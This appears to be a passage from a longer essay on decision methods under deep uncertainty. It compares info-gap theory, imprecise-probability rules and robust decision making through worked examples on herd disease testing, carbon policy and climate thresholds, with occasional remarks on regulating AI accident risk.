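In a 2010 FAQ, Ben-Haim argues that the analysis is not local, because the family of sets usually expands without limit. The family does expand this way, but the calculation does not use all of it. As *Review 2-2022* points out, the analyst stops enlarging the set as soon as it contains one failure. The sets around the institute's estimate grow without limit, but values beyond the first number above 30 do not affect plan A's robustness.

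Ben-Haim gives a stronger reply in his 2012 essay on risk analysis. He argues that the user can be confident only near the best guess if the robustness is small, but over a wide range if it is large. This seems right to me, and it matters for the regulator whose advisers put the chance of a serious accident at one in a thousand and one in twenty. Suppose a policy gives acceptable results for every error up to 60 times the lower estimate. It will then work for any probability up to about 6 per cent, which includes the higher estimate, so the regulator can adopt it without deciding which adviser is right.

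The user still has to judge what counts as large, which is awkward for people who are using the method because they don't know how big the errors could be. But comparing the robustness with the spread of informed people's estimates helps a lot, even if the user doesn't know the true bound.

A small robustness is much less informative, because it shows only that the option fails somewhere near the best guess, not whether it also fails elsewhere. Option Q, for example, has half the robustness of option P but works almost everywhere. The ranking has the same weakness, since it depends only on where each option first fails. A regulator can rely on a large robustness as a guarantee, but should not treat "more robust than the alternative" as a recommendation when both figures are small. Ben-Haim likewise says that a small robustness does not warrant confidence in the decision.

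Ben-Haim also replies that the global alternative may be meaningless when nobody knows where the range ends. His examples are long-range climate models, where scientific disputes may prevent anyone from confidently limiting the errors, and a new species that could change an ecosystem in unknown ways. He argues that when people know so little, they cannot reliably identify the typical cases, let alone the extreme ones.

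Sniedovich partly concedes this. In the 2007 paper he notes that a range should include the adverse cases that matter but leave out those so pessimistic that they make the analysis useless. He quotes the advice, from a textbook on worst-case methods, that planners should choose scenarios "among genuinely likely values". So a global analyst also has to judge what is plausible, but before the calculation instead of after.

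*Review 2-2022* also allows a test of global robustness to use a sample of values instead of the worst case, as long as the sample is large and varied enough to represent the whole range. Suppose someone tests options P and Q at every tenth number from −100 to 100. P passes only at 0, while Q passes at all 21 values. The test exposes P's weakness but misses Q's failure between 1 and 3, which an info-gap analysis would have found first. Each kind of test can miss what the other finds, so a regulator who can run both should do so.

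### The argument among ecologists

Much of this dispute took place among conservationists, because ecologists in Australia and elsewhere had enthusiastically adopted info-gap. In 2006 Atte Moilanen and colleagues, including Mark Burgman, recommended it as standard practice for planning nature reserves. Burgman became the method's main defender in the field.

Burgman defended info-gap in 2008 on practical grounds. He argued that an agency eventually has to commit itself to a decision, such as buying a reserve or building a fence instead of moving a population, and then wants to know how far the facts can depart from its chosen model before the plan stops working. Sniedovich (2008), in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, answered that he knew of no paper in ecology that used info-gap expressly for this modest purpose. He was right that info-gap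 was presented in those papers as a way to make robust decisions under severe uncertainty, and he could quote several that Burgman had co-written. But a stability radius can do the job Burgman described, which is to check a plan that the agency has already chosen for other reasons.

They also disagreed about what question info-gap answers. Ecologists liked to phrase it as "How wrong can one be and still get an acceptable result?" Sniedovich preferred to ask how large the safe region around a given estimate is. His version is more accurate, because the estimate can be wrong by 50 and option Q can still give an acceptable result, although Q's robustness is 1.

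Sniedovich (2012) argued in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, a paper for risk analysts, that a stability radius is "utterly unsuitable" for severe uncertainty when the estimate is poor, the range of possible values is vast and nobody can say which values are likelier. Sniedovich (2012) made the same case to applied ecologists in a second paper, *Fooled by local robustness*. The criticism does not apply to an analyst who has a decent estimate, or some grounds for thinking that the truth is near it. Ben-Haim replied to the first paper in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*, calling the criticism "tendentious" and arguing that a method may start from the analyst's models without being local.

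The most thorough outside assessment is *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (2013), by Keith Hayes and colleagues. In passages that Sniedovich quotes, they raise four concerns: the results are sensitive to the initial estimate, the analysis is local, users choose the scale of the errors arbitrarily, and users bring in ideas of plausibility ad hoc by assuming that values near the estimate are more believable. Hayes and colleagues say this last assumption contradicts the theory's core premise, so conclusions that rest on it have no logical foundation. They also describe the impact of Sniedovich's mathematics as profound. Sniedovich chose these passages, and the paper also reviews the method's strengths. It advises ecologists not to use info-gap by default, and says those who do use it should explain why they expect it to give useful answers in their particular case.

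Burgman and Helen Regan defended the method again in 2014, in a letter to *Ecological Applications*. They argued that people often cannot guess a probability distribution reliably, and that it may then be quicker to draw a horizon of uncertainty around a model and ask how far the ranking of decisions stays stable. This is useful to know, but info-gap robustness measures something slightly different, which is how far the model can be wrong before a decision stops being acceptable. A decision can stay acceptable after the ranking has changed. In the investment example, the 3/5 split still gives an adequate return at (12, 18), although it is no longer the top-ranked split.

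Sniedovich (2014), in *Response to Burgman and Regan*, answered that info-gap was not needed because maximin and the stability radius already existed. That reply is more about which method came first than about whether info-gap is useful. It calls the stability radius a well-established model of local robustness, and local robustness is roughly what Burgman wanted. The two sides have not moved much closer since. Sniedovich later complained that Ben-Haim's 2019 chapter on info-gap did not mention the stability radius.

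Testimony from a former user should carry the most weight. Michael McCarthy, an ecologist at the University of Melbourne, had published four papers that used info-gap. In *Contending with uncertainty in conservation management decisions* (2014), he wrote that he now agreed with the critics that the method overstates how much uncertainty it can handle. He thought phrases such as "voodoo decision making" had probably obscured Sniedovich's case for many ecologists, but he accepted the case.

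McCarthy's reasons come from a worked problem in which a manager has to decide how many hours to spend searching a site for an invasive plant. The manager does not know how quickly a search would find the plant, or how much extra it would cost to deal with if it escaped. McCarthy ran an info-gap analysis and found that the most robust search time varied with the initial guesses and with the way he scaled the errors. A manager with no basis for those choices could not justify choosing one search time over another. McCarthy therefore concluded that info-gap can help only someone who already has a reasonable best guess.

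McCarthy also argued that an info-gap model needs much the same information as a probability distribution, namely a central value and a description of the spread around it. That is a little too strong, because a distribution, unlike the nested sets, also specifies how likely each value is. But his argument weakens the claim that info-gap helps people who can't choose a distribution. He still thought the method helpful for studying errors around a given estimate, but complained that its supporters had advertised it for something else.

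The same article solves the search problem without estimating the probability that the plant is present or the speed of detection. Suppose that removing the plant takes 3 hours if the manager finds it and 10 hours if it escapes, and that the manager wants to spend no more than 6 hours in total. Then the best plan is to search for 3 hours. More searching raises the chance of finding the plant, but after 3 hours there would be too little time left to remove it within the limit. The manager has set a critical requirement, as in info-gap, but this plan is best however likely the plant is to be there and however hard it is to spot, as long as more searching makes the manager less likely to miss it. Few problems have such a simple solution, and McCarthy notes that the manager may find it hard to justify a limit of exactly 6 hours.

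## Comparison with imprecise probability on an animal-inspection problem

McCarthy objected that info-gap requires nearly as much information as a probability distribution. Imprecise probability is another option for people who cannot defend a single distribution, since it lets them work with many at once. In *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, Troffaes and Gosling (2011) applied info-gap, imprecise probability and an ordinary Bayesian analysis to the same problem. They proved that info-gap and imprecise probability agree under fairly mild conditions.

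### Deciding with a set of probabilities

*Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill 2018) describes a doctor who gives each of two patients a two-thirds probability of having a disease that calls for invasive treatment. The first patient's tests all support that figure, while the second patient's tests contradict each other. On the Bayesian account, a rational person assigns a single probability to each event and picks the option with the highest expected value, so the doctor must recommend the same treatment to both. Hill thinks it would be reasonable to be more cautious with the second patient. A set of distributions at least lets the doctor record the difference, for example by using only two-thirds for the first patient and every probability from 0.4 to 0.9 for the second.

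George Boole and John Maynard Keynes experimented with ranges of probability. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed a modern version from the 1970s on, and the statistician Peter Walley gave the field its name in a 1991 book. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out what preferences someone has if they judge each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of distributions.

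Walley interpreted the ends of a probability range as prices. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which at least 10 are black and at least 20 are white. The probability of drawing black is between 0.10 and 0.80. A cautious person might pay up to 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the ball is black, sell such a ticket for 80 cents or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between.

That refusal is a problem for someone who has to act. One option may have the higher expected value under some distributions in the set and the lower one under others. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out that the set then gives only a partial ranking, so a decision maker who relies on it alone can end up undecided. There are several rules for making a choice based on the set. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes 2018, first published in 2007)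 compares them using six bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28 and 70 per cent.

| Bet | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Lowest expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 |

Gamma-minimax picks the option with the lowest worst-case expected loss. For gains, this is the option with the highest figure in the last column, which is bet 5.

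Maximality, Walley's rule, rejects an option only if some other option does better under every distribution in the set. It rejects bet 4 because that bet's expected gain is at most 2.30, while bet 5 always gives 2.35. It rejects bet 6 because bet 1 beats it whenever the chance of heads is below 75 per cent. Bets 1, 2, 3 and 5 remain.

Levi's rule, called E-admissibility, permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Bet 2 is best if the chance of heads is below 40 per cent, bet 3 if it is between 40 and 67 per cent, and bet 1 if it is higher. Bet 5 is never best, so this rule drops the very bet that gamma-minimax selects. Troffaes gives a reason to side with Levi here. Someone who draws lots, taking bet 2 with a probability of one-fifth and bet 3 otherwise, has an expected gain of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and that is more than 2.35. (A ministry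 might have trouble defending a policy it had chosen by lot, though.)

Troffaes proves that every gamma-minimax or E-admissible choice is maximal. A gamma-minimax choice must be maximal because any option that did better under every distribution would also have a better worst expected result. Maximality and E-admissibility rule out more options as the set of distributions shrinks. Gamma-minimax usually selects a single option however large the set is, and under complete ignorance it becomes plain maximin. A regulator therefore has to choose between a rule that always produces a recommendation and one that leaves several options open when the evidence is too thin to decide between them. Bradley defended sets of probabilities in a thesis and then applied these rules to climate decisions, but came to largely negative conclusions about how much they help.

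### How many animals to test

In the inspection problem, a herd of 250 animals arrives at the British border. Inspectors choose how many to test, and the authorities destroy the whole herd if any animal tests positive. Troffaes and Gosling adapted the model from Joe Moffitt and colleagues, who had used info-gap to plan searches of shipping containers for invasive species.

All costs are in the same arbitrary units. Testing m animals costs 1,000(m − 1)², so ten tests cost 81,000 and twenty cost 361,000. Destroying the herd costs 100,000. If one or more infected animals get through, the cost is 10 million. The test is very accurate: it detects an infected animal with a probability of 0.9999 and clears a healthy one with a probability of 0.999. The expected loss is therefore:

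cost of testing + 100,000 × P(herd destroyed) + 10,000,000 × P(infection gets through)

Both probabilities depend on r, the chance that an animal is infected. Little is known about r except that it is small, because exotic diseases rarely arrive and new strains keep appearing. Troffaes and Gosling assume that infections are independent of each other, which they describe as the worst case. If one sick animal infected the whole herd at once, a single test would be enough.

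The Bayesian analysis puts a probability distribution on r and minimises the expected loss. It uses four distributions with the same standard deviation, 0.001, and different means. The best number of tests is 2 for a mean rate of 0.0002, 3 for 0.0004, 6 for 0.0008 and 10 for 0.0016. The choice of distribution also greatly affects the probability of an outbreak, which ranged from 3 to 50 per cent with ten animals tested when a wider range of distributions was tried.

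In the info-gap analysis, the critical requirement is a ceiling on the expected loss, and the nested sets are intervals of infection rates from 0 to h. The expected loss rises with the infection rate over the relevant range, so the worst rate in each interval is h. With a ceiling of 3 million, the info-gap choice is to test 10 animals, which keeps the expected loss within the ceiling at any infection rate up to 0.00148.

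They used the same horizons for maximality. At each horizon h, the set contains every distribution of r that assigns zero probability to rates above h.

| Ceiling on expected loss | Info-gap choice | Infection rate tolerated | Numbers that maximality permits at that horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 2 | 0.00021 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 million | 4 | 0.00043 | 1 to 4 |
| 2 million | 6 | 0.00091 | 1 to 6 |
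| 3 million | 10 | 0.00148 | 1 to 10 |
| 4 million | 13 | 0.00216 | 1 to 13 |

The ranges follow from the cost formula. At an infection rate of 0.00148, testing a tenth animal lowers the expected loss, excluding testing costs, by about 17,100 and costs 17,000, so it is barely worthwhile. An eleventh test would save about as much but cost 19,000. At lower rates each test saves less, and the best number of tests falls one at a time from ten to one as the rate approaches zero. Each number from 1 to 10 is therefore best at some rate in the interval, so maximality cannot reject any of them, and E-admissibility would keep the same ten.

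Maximality rejects testing no animals, but only because of a quirk in the formula, under which zero tests cost 1,000 and one test costs nothing. If zero tests were free, inspectors following maximality could pass every herd untested, because that is the best choice when the infection rate is zero, and every set includes a rate of zero.

Info-gap and the Bayesian analysis both recommend ten tests, but this is not strong evidence for either. Troffaes and Gosling find the agreement unsurprising, since the two calculations assume uncertainty of a similar order. Both recommendations fall to six tests under different inputs, a mean of 0.0008 for the Bayesian analysis and a ceiling of 2 million for info-gap. The number of tests also makes little difference. At a rate of 0.00148 the expected loss is about 3.08 million with one test and 3.00 million with ten, because ten tests cover only 4 per cent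 of the herd. Testing one animal would do almost as well as following any of the three methods, since by the same formula it keeps the expected loss under 3 million at any rate up to about 0.00144, which is only 3 per cent below the best robustness available.

A safety regulator ought to know that, in the info-gap column, a stricter ceiling on losses leads to less testing. An official who lowers the tolerable loss from 3 million to 500,000 ends up testing 2 animals instead of 10. The lower ceiling can be met only if infection is very rare, and in that case most tests are not worth their cost. The arithmetic is correct, but people who set a stricter requirement usually expect it to produce more inspection.

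The study also leaves out much of the real uncertainty. It fixes the cost of an outbreak at 10 million units, although Troffaes and Gosling report that foot-and-mouth disease cost the British government £2.6 billion in 2001, that BSE (mad cow disease) cost it more than £5 billion, and that an unknown disease could cost anything from £0.5 billion to £6 billion. They say they kept the model simple to bring out the differences between methods. An AI regulator would seldom face a problem where the harm is agreed and only one probability is disputed.

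### The two theorems

In the herd problem, every info-gap choice was also maximal, and Troffaes and Gosling prove a general result that explains why. They first generalize info-gap by replacing its nested sets of values with nested sets of probability distributions, 𝓜ₕ. The only condition is that increasing h never removes a distribution from the set. Ordinary info-gap is the special case in which 𝓜ₕ contains every distribution confined to the values in U(h, ũ).

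Let P̄ₕ(L(d, ·)) be the highest expected loss that option d can have under any distribution in 𝓜ₕ, and let L_c be the ceiling. The robustness of d is then:

ĥ(d, L_c) = the largest h such that P̄ₕ(L(d, ·)) ≤ L_c

Let L*(h) be the best worst-case loss at horizon h, meaning the smallest value of P̄ₕ(L(d, ·)) that any option d achieves. This is the loss that a gamma-minimax user would accept. It never falls as h grows, because enlarging the set cannot lower any option's worst-case loss.

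Their first theorem has two conditions:

1. L*(h) = L_c. The ceiling equals the best worst-case loss at horizon h.
2. ∂₊L*(h) > 0. That loss is rising at h, where ∂₊ is the slope just to the right.

If both hold, info-gap with ceiling L_c and gamma-minimax at horizon h select exactly the same options:

arg max over d of ĥ(d, L_c) = arg min over d of P̄ₕ(L(d, ·))

Since L* equals the ceiling L_c at h and is rising there, no option stays under the ceiling at any horizon beyond h. The greatest achievable robustness is therefore h. The options that achieve it are those whose worst expected loss at h is at most L_c. These are the gamma-minimax options, because L_c is the lowest worst-case loss available at h.

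In the herd problem, L* is 3 million and rising at a horizon of 0.00148, and ten tests is the choice under both rules. Sniedovich showed that info-gap is a case of maximin by redefining the decisions and payoffs, whereas this theorem leaves the options and losses unchanged.

The theorem also explains why the info-gap and maximin users chose differently in Ben-Haim's example of two guaranteed rewards. The info-gap user required a reward of 5, but the best guaranteed reward at the maximin user's horizon of 3 was only 3, so the first condition failed. The two users disagree only when the info-gap user's requirement does not match the maximin user's horizon.

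Troffaes and Gosling give an example of what happens when the second condition fails. Option 1 has a worst expected loss of 0 up to a horizon h of 1, after which the loss rises as h − 1. Option 2 has a worst expected loss of 0 up to a horizon of 2, after which the loss rises as h − 2. At h = 1 both losses are 0, so gamma-minimax ranks the options equally. With a loss ceiling of 0, info-gap gives option 1 a robustness of 1 and option 2 a robustness of 2, so it ranks option 2 higher. They think any reasonable person would also prefer option 2, and this seems right. In their other counterexample the losses jump, and gamma-minimax gives the better ranking.

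The second theorem brings in maximality. Write D*(L_c) for the options that info-gap selects at ceiling L_c. If ∂₊L*(h′) > 0 for every h′ from 0 to h, then every option in D*(L*(h′)), for every such h′, is maximal at horizon h. In symbols, each such option d satisfies:

P̄ₕ(L(d′, ·) − L(d, ·)) ≥ 0 for every other option d′

This means that no rival has a lower expected loss than d under every distribution in 𝓜ₕ. It follows from the first theorem. An info-gap choice at a smaller horizon is a gamma-minimax choice at that horizon, and hence maximal there. It stays maximal when the set is enlarged, because a rival would then have to beat it under even more distributions.

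In the herd problem, the info-gap choices across all ceilings up to 3 million include all ten maximal options. In general, they may include only some of the maximal options. A robustness curve can give an imprecise-probability analyst a quick lower bound on how many options are maximal. Troffaes and Gosling also suggest using such curves to help people say how much extra cost they would accept for more protection.

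### An easy case for info-gap

Someone who prefers to think in probabilities can run an info-gap analysis on nested sets of distributions, so the two approaches are less opposed than the dispute over info-gap suggests. But the herd study does not address the objection that troubled McCarthy and Sniedovich most, because its intervals start at an infection rate of zero and are not centred on an expert's best guess that someone could dispute.

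A dispute over the initial guess would not have changed the ranking here, because a higher infection rate is always worse. An inspector who centred the intervals on 0.0005 would still find that ten tests tolerate the highest rate under the 3 million ceiling. A different guess would change the reported robustness, though, and an inspector who started from 0.0016 would find that no number of tests meets the ceiling. The study does not test harder cases, in which several quantities are uncertain or some options fail when a quantity is higher than guessed and others when it is lower.

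Starting from zero is a good idea when the harm rises steadily with a single probability. The regulator could find the highest accident probability at which each policy is still acceptable, and would not need to center the analysis on either adviser's estimate.

### Who chooses the size of the set?

Like maximin users, users of gamma-minimax or maximality must fix the size of the set in advance, while info-gap users choose only the ceiling. If L* is continuous and always rising, each ceiling corresponds to exactly one horizon, so an inspector who chooses a ceiling of 3 million gets the same recommendation as one who believes the infection rate lies between 0 and 0.00148.

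But the info-gap inspector may not believe this. Suppose the evidence is consistent with rates as high as 0.005. Under the study's cost formula, gamma-minimax over that wider range recommends 25 tests, with an expected loss of about 6.4 million at the worst rate. Info-gap with the 3 million ceiling still recommends 10. Which is better depends on whether 3 million is a real limit, beyond which extra losses hardly matter, or just a figure someone hoped to stay under. For most public losses it is probably the latter, in which case the evidence about the range should affect the number of tests.

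But someone has to get a range from the evidence. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) makes this the first step, in which the analyst lists every probability distribution that the evidence supports without singling one out as correct. These distributions may come from rival summaries of the data, different models, or quantities known only to within an interval. The value of more research then depends on both the set and the decision rule, so an agency may need to settle on a rule before it can judge whether a study is worth paying for.

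With enough data, statistics can fix the size of the set. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) builds the set from the models whose relative likelihood is above a threshold. Relative likelihood compares how well a model fits the data with how well the best-fitting model does. Wilks' theorem links the threshold to a level of statistical confidence when the sample is large and certain regularity conditions hold. For a single unknown number, a threshold of about 0.15 gives roughly 95 per cent confidence.

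Suppose inspectors had tested 2,000 earlier animals and found no infection. The best-fitting rate is zero, and rates up to about 0.00095 have a relative likelihood of at least 0.15. This gives the inspectors an upper limit based on data rather than on a budget. But the link between that cutoff and 95 per cent confidence is unreliable here, because Wilks' theorem assumes that the true value is not at the edge of the possible range, and zero is at the edge. Anyone estimating the chance of a kind of AI accident that has never happened would face the same problem, and their past cases would be much less uniform.

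Hill takes a different approach and refuses to pick one set. A single set treats confidence as all or nothing: people hold a probability judgment fully if every distribution in the set agrees with it, and otherwise not at all. Hill instead represents belief by a nested family of sets, where larger sets correspond to higher confidence. (Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed something similar in 1982, and Robert Nau in 1992.) The stakes then determine which set to use. The more that depends on a decision, the more confidence someone should have in a belief before relying on it. Combined with gamma-minimax, the rule is to choose the option f that maximises:

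min over p in D(f) of Eₚ[u(f)]

Here Eₚ[u(f)] is the expected utility of f under the distribution p, and D(f) is the set of distributions the decision maker considers appropriate for an option with f's stakes. Someone betting a dollar on a ball from an unfamiliar urn might use a single best guess of the probability, but every probability from 0 to 1 if a billion dollars were at stake.

Hill's approach and the widened version of info-gap both use nested sets. Info-gap derives the horizon from the ceiling, whereas Hill's decision maker chooses it according to the stakes. Hill (2025) argues in a seminar talk, *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, that this keeps facts and values apart. If one minister uses a larger fixed set than another, an observer can't tell whether that minister knows less or is more cautious. In Hill's scheme, scientists supply the whole family of sets, and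 policy makers choose how much confidence to demand.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) already attaches confidence levels to its probability judgments, as this method requires. For the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, it gives a best estimate of 3°C. It has high confidence that the figure is likely (at least 66 per cent probable) to be between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C. A government planning something expensive and irreversible could insist on high confidence and leave out the second judgment. The set of distributions would then be larger and the plan more cautious.

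This is an attractive division of labour, and info-gap has nothing quite like it. But no formula determines how much confidence a decision requires. In AI safety, the stakes may be so high that hardly any judgment meets the required level of confidence, which would make the set of distributions very large. Gamma-minimax would then mean planning for the worst distribution anyone can think of, and maximality would permit nearly any policy.

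Hill has also worked on the case where experts disagree, which matters most for the regulator. In a paper of July 2026, Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, builds an expert's nested sets around that expert's own estimate p:

c(o) = { q : w·ρ(q, p) ≤ o }

The set at confidence level o contains every distribution q whose distance ρ from p, multiplied by a weight w, is at most o. These are info-gap sets around the nominal estimate p. Hill also provides a way to combine several such families, which info-gap lacks. Each expert gives up the judgments they are least sure of until the remaining ones are consistent, and the group's confidence in the resulting compromise depends on how confident each expert is in the judgments they keep.

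The paper's example is a central bank committee of two. Laura, who specialises in the labour market, thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a rise in interest rates will do little harm there, and a 10 per cent chance that it will do little harm to real estate. Ray, who specialises in real estate, reverses the two figures. Both put the chance of little harm in both sectors at 9 per cent, and averaging their probabilities preserves that figure whatever weights the committee uses. Yet if each is right about their own field, the chance is at least 80 per cent. Hill's method can give more weight to each expert's views on their own subject, which ordinary averaging cannot do. The same false agreement could easily arise in AI policy, which draws on experts on the models, the likely targets of misuse and the institutions.

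The method still needs a measure of distance, and the result can depend heavily on it. In the 2025 talk, Hill shows that squared distance, one natural choice, gives the ordinary weighted average of the experts' probabilities, while relative entropy, a measure from information theory, gives a geometric average. The regulator's advisers put the probability of an accident at one in a thousand and one in twenty. With equal weights, squared distance gives a combined probability of about 2.6 per cent, and relative entropy gives about 0.7 per cent. The advisers' evidence about accidents does not determine which distance to use.

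## Comparison with robust decision making in climate and water planning

Hill's method combines the advisers' estimates before anyone looks at the policies. In robust decision making (RDM), analysts first find the conditions in which each policy fails, then ask how likely those conditions are, and sometimes they don't need an agreed answer. Three studies, one on climate policy and two on water supply, have compared info-gap with RDM or a closely related method. In all three, the methods' results differed at least partly.

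### How RDM works

RDM grew out of an argument at RAND in the 1980s about computer simulations of war. When a British task force set sail for the Falkland Islands in April 1982, staff who distrusted the simulations challenged the modellers to predict the campaign. The modellers knew which forces were on each side and had two months to do the work, but they declined, saying their models were meant for insight and not prediction. The sceptics wondered how useful such insight was.

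RDM's developers answered that a model too crude for forecasting can still help people find plans that work under many different assumptions. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast this with the usual practice of using models and data to describe one best-estimate future. An RDM study has five steps, and the parties often go back to an earlier one:

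1. The parties list the policies, the uncertainties, the goals and the models that connect them. People who disagree about the future can each have their own assumptions included.
2. Analysts run every policy through the models in a large number of futures. A future is one complete set of values for the uncertain quantities.
3. They look for the conditions that make each policy fail. An algorithm searches the results for a short description that covers most of the failures. A water company might learn, for example, that its plan usually fails when demand grows by more than 10 per cent and summer river flows fall by more than 20 per cent.
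4. The parties compare how the policies do under those conditions, and ask how likely the conditions would have to be to change their choice.
5. They revise the policies and test them again. The new versions are often adaptive, meaning that they specify what to do now, which warning signs to watch for and what to do if one appears.

Analysts can score a policy against a fixed standard, such as a legal limit on water shortages. They can also use regret, which is the gap between the policy's result and the best result available in the same future. If u(s, f) is the value of policy s in future f, then:

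regret(s, f) = [max over s′ of u(s′, f)] − u(s, f)

Regret is useful when some futures are bad whatever anyone does, because it doesn't penalise a policy for harm that no policy could have prevented.

The analysts then have to turn thousands of scores into one judgment. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. RDM analysts more often count the futures in which the result, or the regret, stays within some limit, and prefer the policy with the highest count. Info-gap users rank policies by the distance to the nearest failure, so the two methods would put the earlier options P and Q in opposite orders.

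RDM appeals to divided groups mainly because their members need not agree about the future before the work starts. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019) describes its use in water planning and climate policy. In one case, analysts working for the US Bureau of Reclamation and the parties that share the Colorado River worked out the best set of projects for each of many futures. The plan began with the projects that were in the best set for most futures and left the rest for later, depending on how conditions changed.

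### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

In an early application of these steps, *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked whether governments should subsidise low-emission energy technology as well as taxing carbon. Standard economics favours the tax alone unless markets fail in some way. One such failure occurs when early buyers make a new technology cheaper and better understood for everyone else but don't receive most of that benefit themselves. Nobody knew how large this effect would be, and people's views of it tended to follow their views of government.

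Robalino and Lempert built a model of an economy in which many producers choose between high-, medium- and low-emission energy. The producers differ in what they want from a technology and in how much risk they will accept, and they learn about new technologies by asking others who have tried them. The model has more than 40 parameters. Robalino and Lempert set a range for each uncertain parameter and discarded combinations that contradicted the historical record. The model had to reproduce the market shares and emissions of the mid-1990s, and no technology could go from 1 to 50 per cent of the market in less than 20 years. A computer search found 1,611 such combinations, which led to emissions anywhere from 1 billion to over 30 billion tonnes a year.

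Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax alone, a technology subsidy alone and the two combined. Both policies are adaptive. The tax starts at 100 dollars per ton of carbon and rises by 5 per cent a year, but returns to 100 dollars if the world economy stops growing. The subsidy pays 40 per cent of the cost of low-emission technology. It ends permanently when the technology reaches half the market, or after 15 years if it has not reached 20 per cent by then.

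They used the 1,611 combinations to find which parameters most influenced the market share of low-emission technology in 2045. The four most influential were how fast costs fall with use, how much producers learn from each other, how cautious they are and how much their preferences vary. They added a fifth, the damage from climate change, and ran the policies over a grid of values for all five, with every other parameter at its average. They measured regret in world economic output from 1995 to 2045.

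The tax alone did best when producers were much alike, learned little from each other and gained little from wider use of the technology. The combination did best in most other cases, and the subsidy alone was never a serious option. Robalino and Lempert found that, to prefer the combination, someone would have to believe there is at least about a one-in-three chance that the benefits to later buyers are important. People who put that chance at 40 per cent and at 90 per cent can therefore support the same policy.

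As a last step, they checked for mistakes by searching about 5,000 points across the full range of parameters for cases in which the tax alone did better than the combination. They found some with no learning, some with little learning and identical preferences, and some in which energy costs had no effect on growth. At other points, the results varied so much from run to run that they could not tell which policy did better. An info-gap analysis has no equivalent of this search, which can find a problem far from where the analysis started.

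The study still relied partly on best guesses. Robalino and Lempert designed the tax and the subsidy by optimizing each with every parameter at its average value, although early tests suggested that this made little difference. The odds of one to two also depend on the grid, because the calculation divides probability equally among several of its levels. They admit that their model of how producers learn from each other is "almost certainly a poor representation" of real networks. Even so, the study has held up well as a demonstration of the method. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still explains RDM with a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies.

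### Info-gap and RDM on one climate problem

In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (2012), Hall, Lempert and colleagues used both methods to study how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions when the climate may have a dangerous threshold. Lempert had helped create RDM, and Jim Hall had used info-gap to study flood risk, so the team had experience with both methods.

In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, Sniedovich reviewed a 2011 draft that compared four strategies over 2,662 combinations of values for four uncertain quantities. The draft used a modified version of DICE, a model that weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. In the modified version, a major system of Atlantic currents collapses, at great economic cost, if carbon dioxide in the air passes an uncertain level.

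The info-gap analysis also needed nested sets around a best estimate. Roach, Kapelan and colleagues report in *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management* that Hall's team combined ellipsoids with simple intervals so that the uncertainty would grow at a uniform rate. An ellipsoid allows several quantities to be wrong together but not to all reach their extremes at once. Choosing its shape requires judging how large an error in one quantity counts as equal to a given error in another, and RDM doesn't require that judgment.

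Hall and colleagues found that the two methods led to "similar but not identical policy recommendations". They list three differences: the order of the analysis, how the methods treat losses and gains, and how they handle imprecise probabilities. An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows how each difference can matter.

Suppose carbon dioxide peaks at 700 parts per million under a slow path of emission cuts and at 550 under a fast path. The fast path costs 2 units more. The currents collapse if the peak is above a threshold, and a collapse costs 10 units. An analyst tries 13 possible thresholds, from 400 to 1,000 parts per million in steps of 50.

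| Threshold (parts per million) | Number of futures | What happens | Regret of slow path | Regret of fast path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 to 500 | 3 | Collapse on both paths | 0 | 2 |
| 550 to 650 | 3 | Collapse on the slow path only | 8 | 0 |
| 700 to 1,000 | 7 | No collapse | 0 | 2 |

An info-gap user starts with a best guess, such as a threshold of 800, and a critical requirement, such as that the currents must not collapse. The slow path meets the requirement as long as the threshold is no more than 12.5 per cent below the guess, and the fast path as long as it is no more than about 31 per cent below. Info-gap therefore recommends the fast path as more robust. An RDM user starts with the whole table, which, unlike the two robustness figures, shows that if the threshold is below 550, the fast path costs more and the currents collapse anyway.

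The two methods also treat gains differently. If the threshold turns out to be 900, a government on the fast path has spent 2 units unnecessarily. Regret includes those 2 units, just as it would include a loss of 2 units from any other cause. Info-gap robustness does not, because both paths meet the requirement. To account for them, an info-gap user would have to set a second requirement on cost or look for the possible saving in the opportuneness function.

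RDM does not give a single answer here either. The largest regret is 8 for the slow path and 2 for the fast path, so Savage's rule favours the fast path. If the analyst counts the futures in which regret is no more than 1, the slow path does better, with 10 futures against 3. If the limit is 2, the fast path does better, with 13 futures against 10. A regulator who hires an RDM analyst should therefore ask to see the result under several rules, since nothing in the method makes any one rule correct.

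RDM is most useful when the parties disagree about probabilities. Let p be the probability that the threshold lies in the middle band. The expected regret is 8p for the slow path and 2(1 − p) for the fast one, so the fast path is better if p is above 20 per cent. Someone who puts p at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 15 per cent can both support the slow path without settling their disagreement. An info-gap user could find the same cutoff by treating p as the uncertain quantity, but would have to report it as a distance from one party's estimate.

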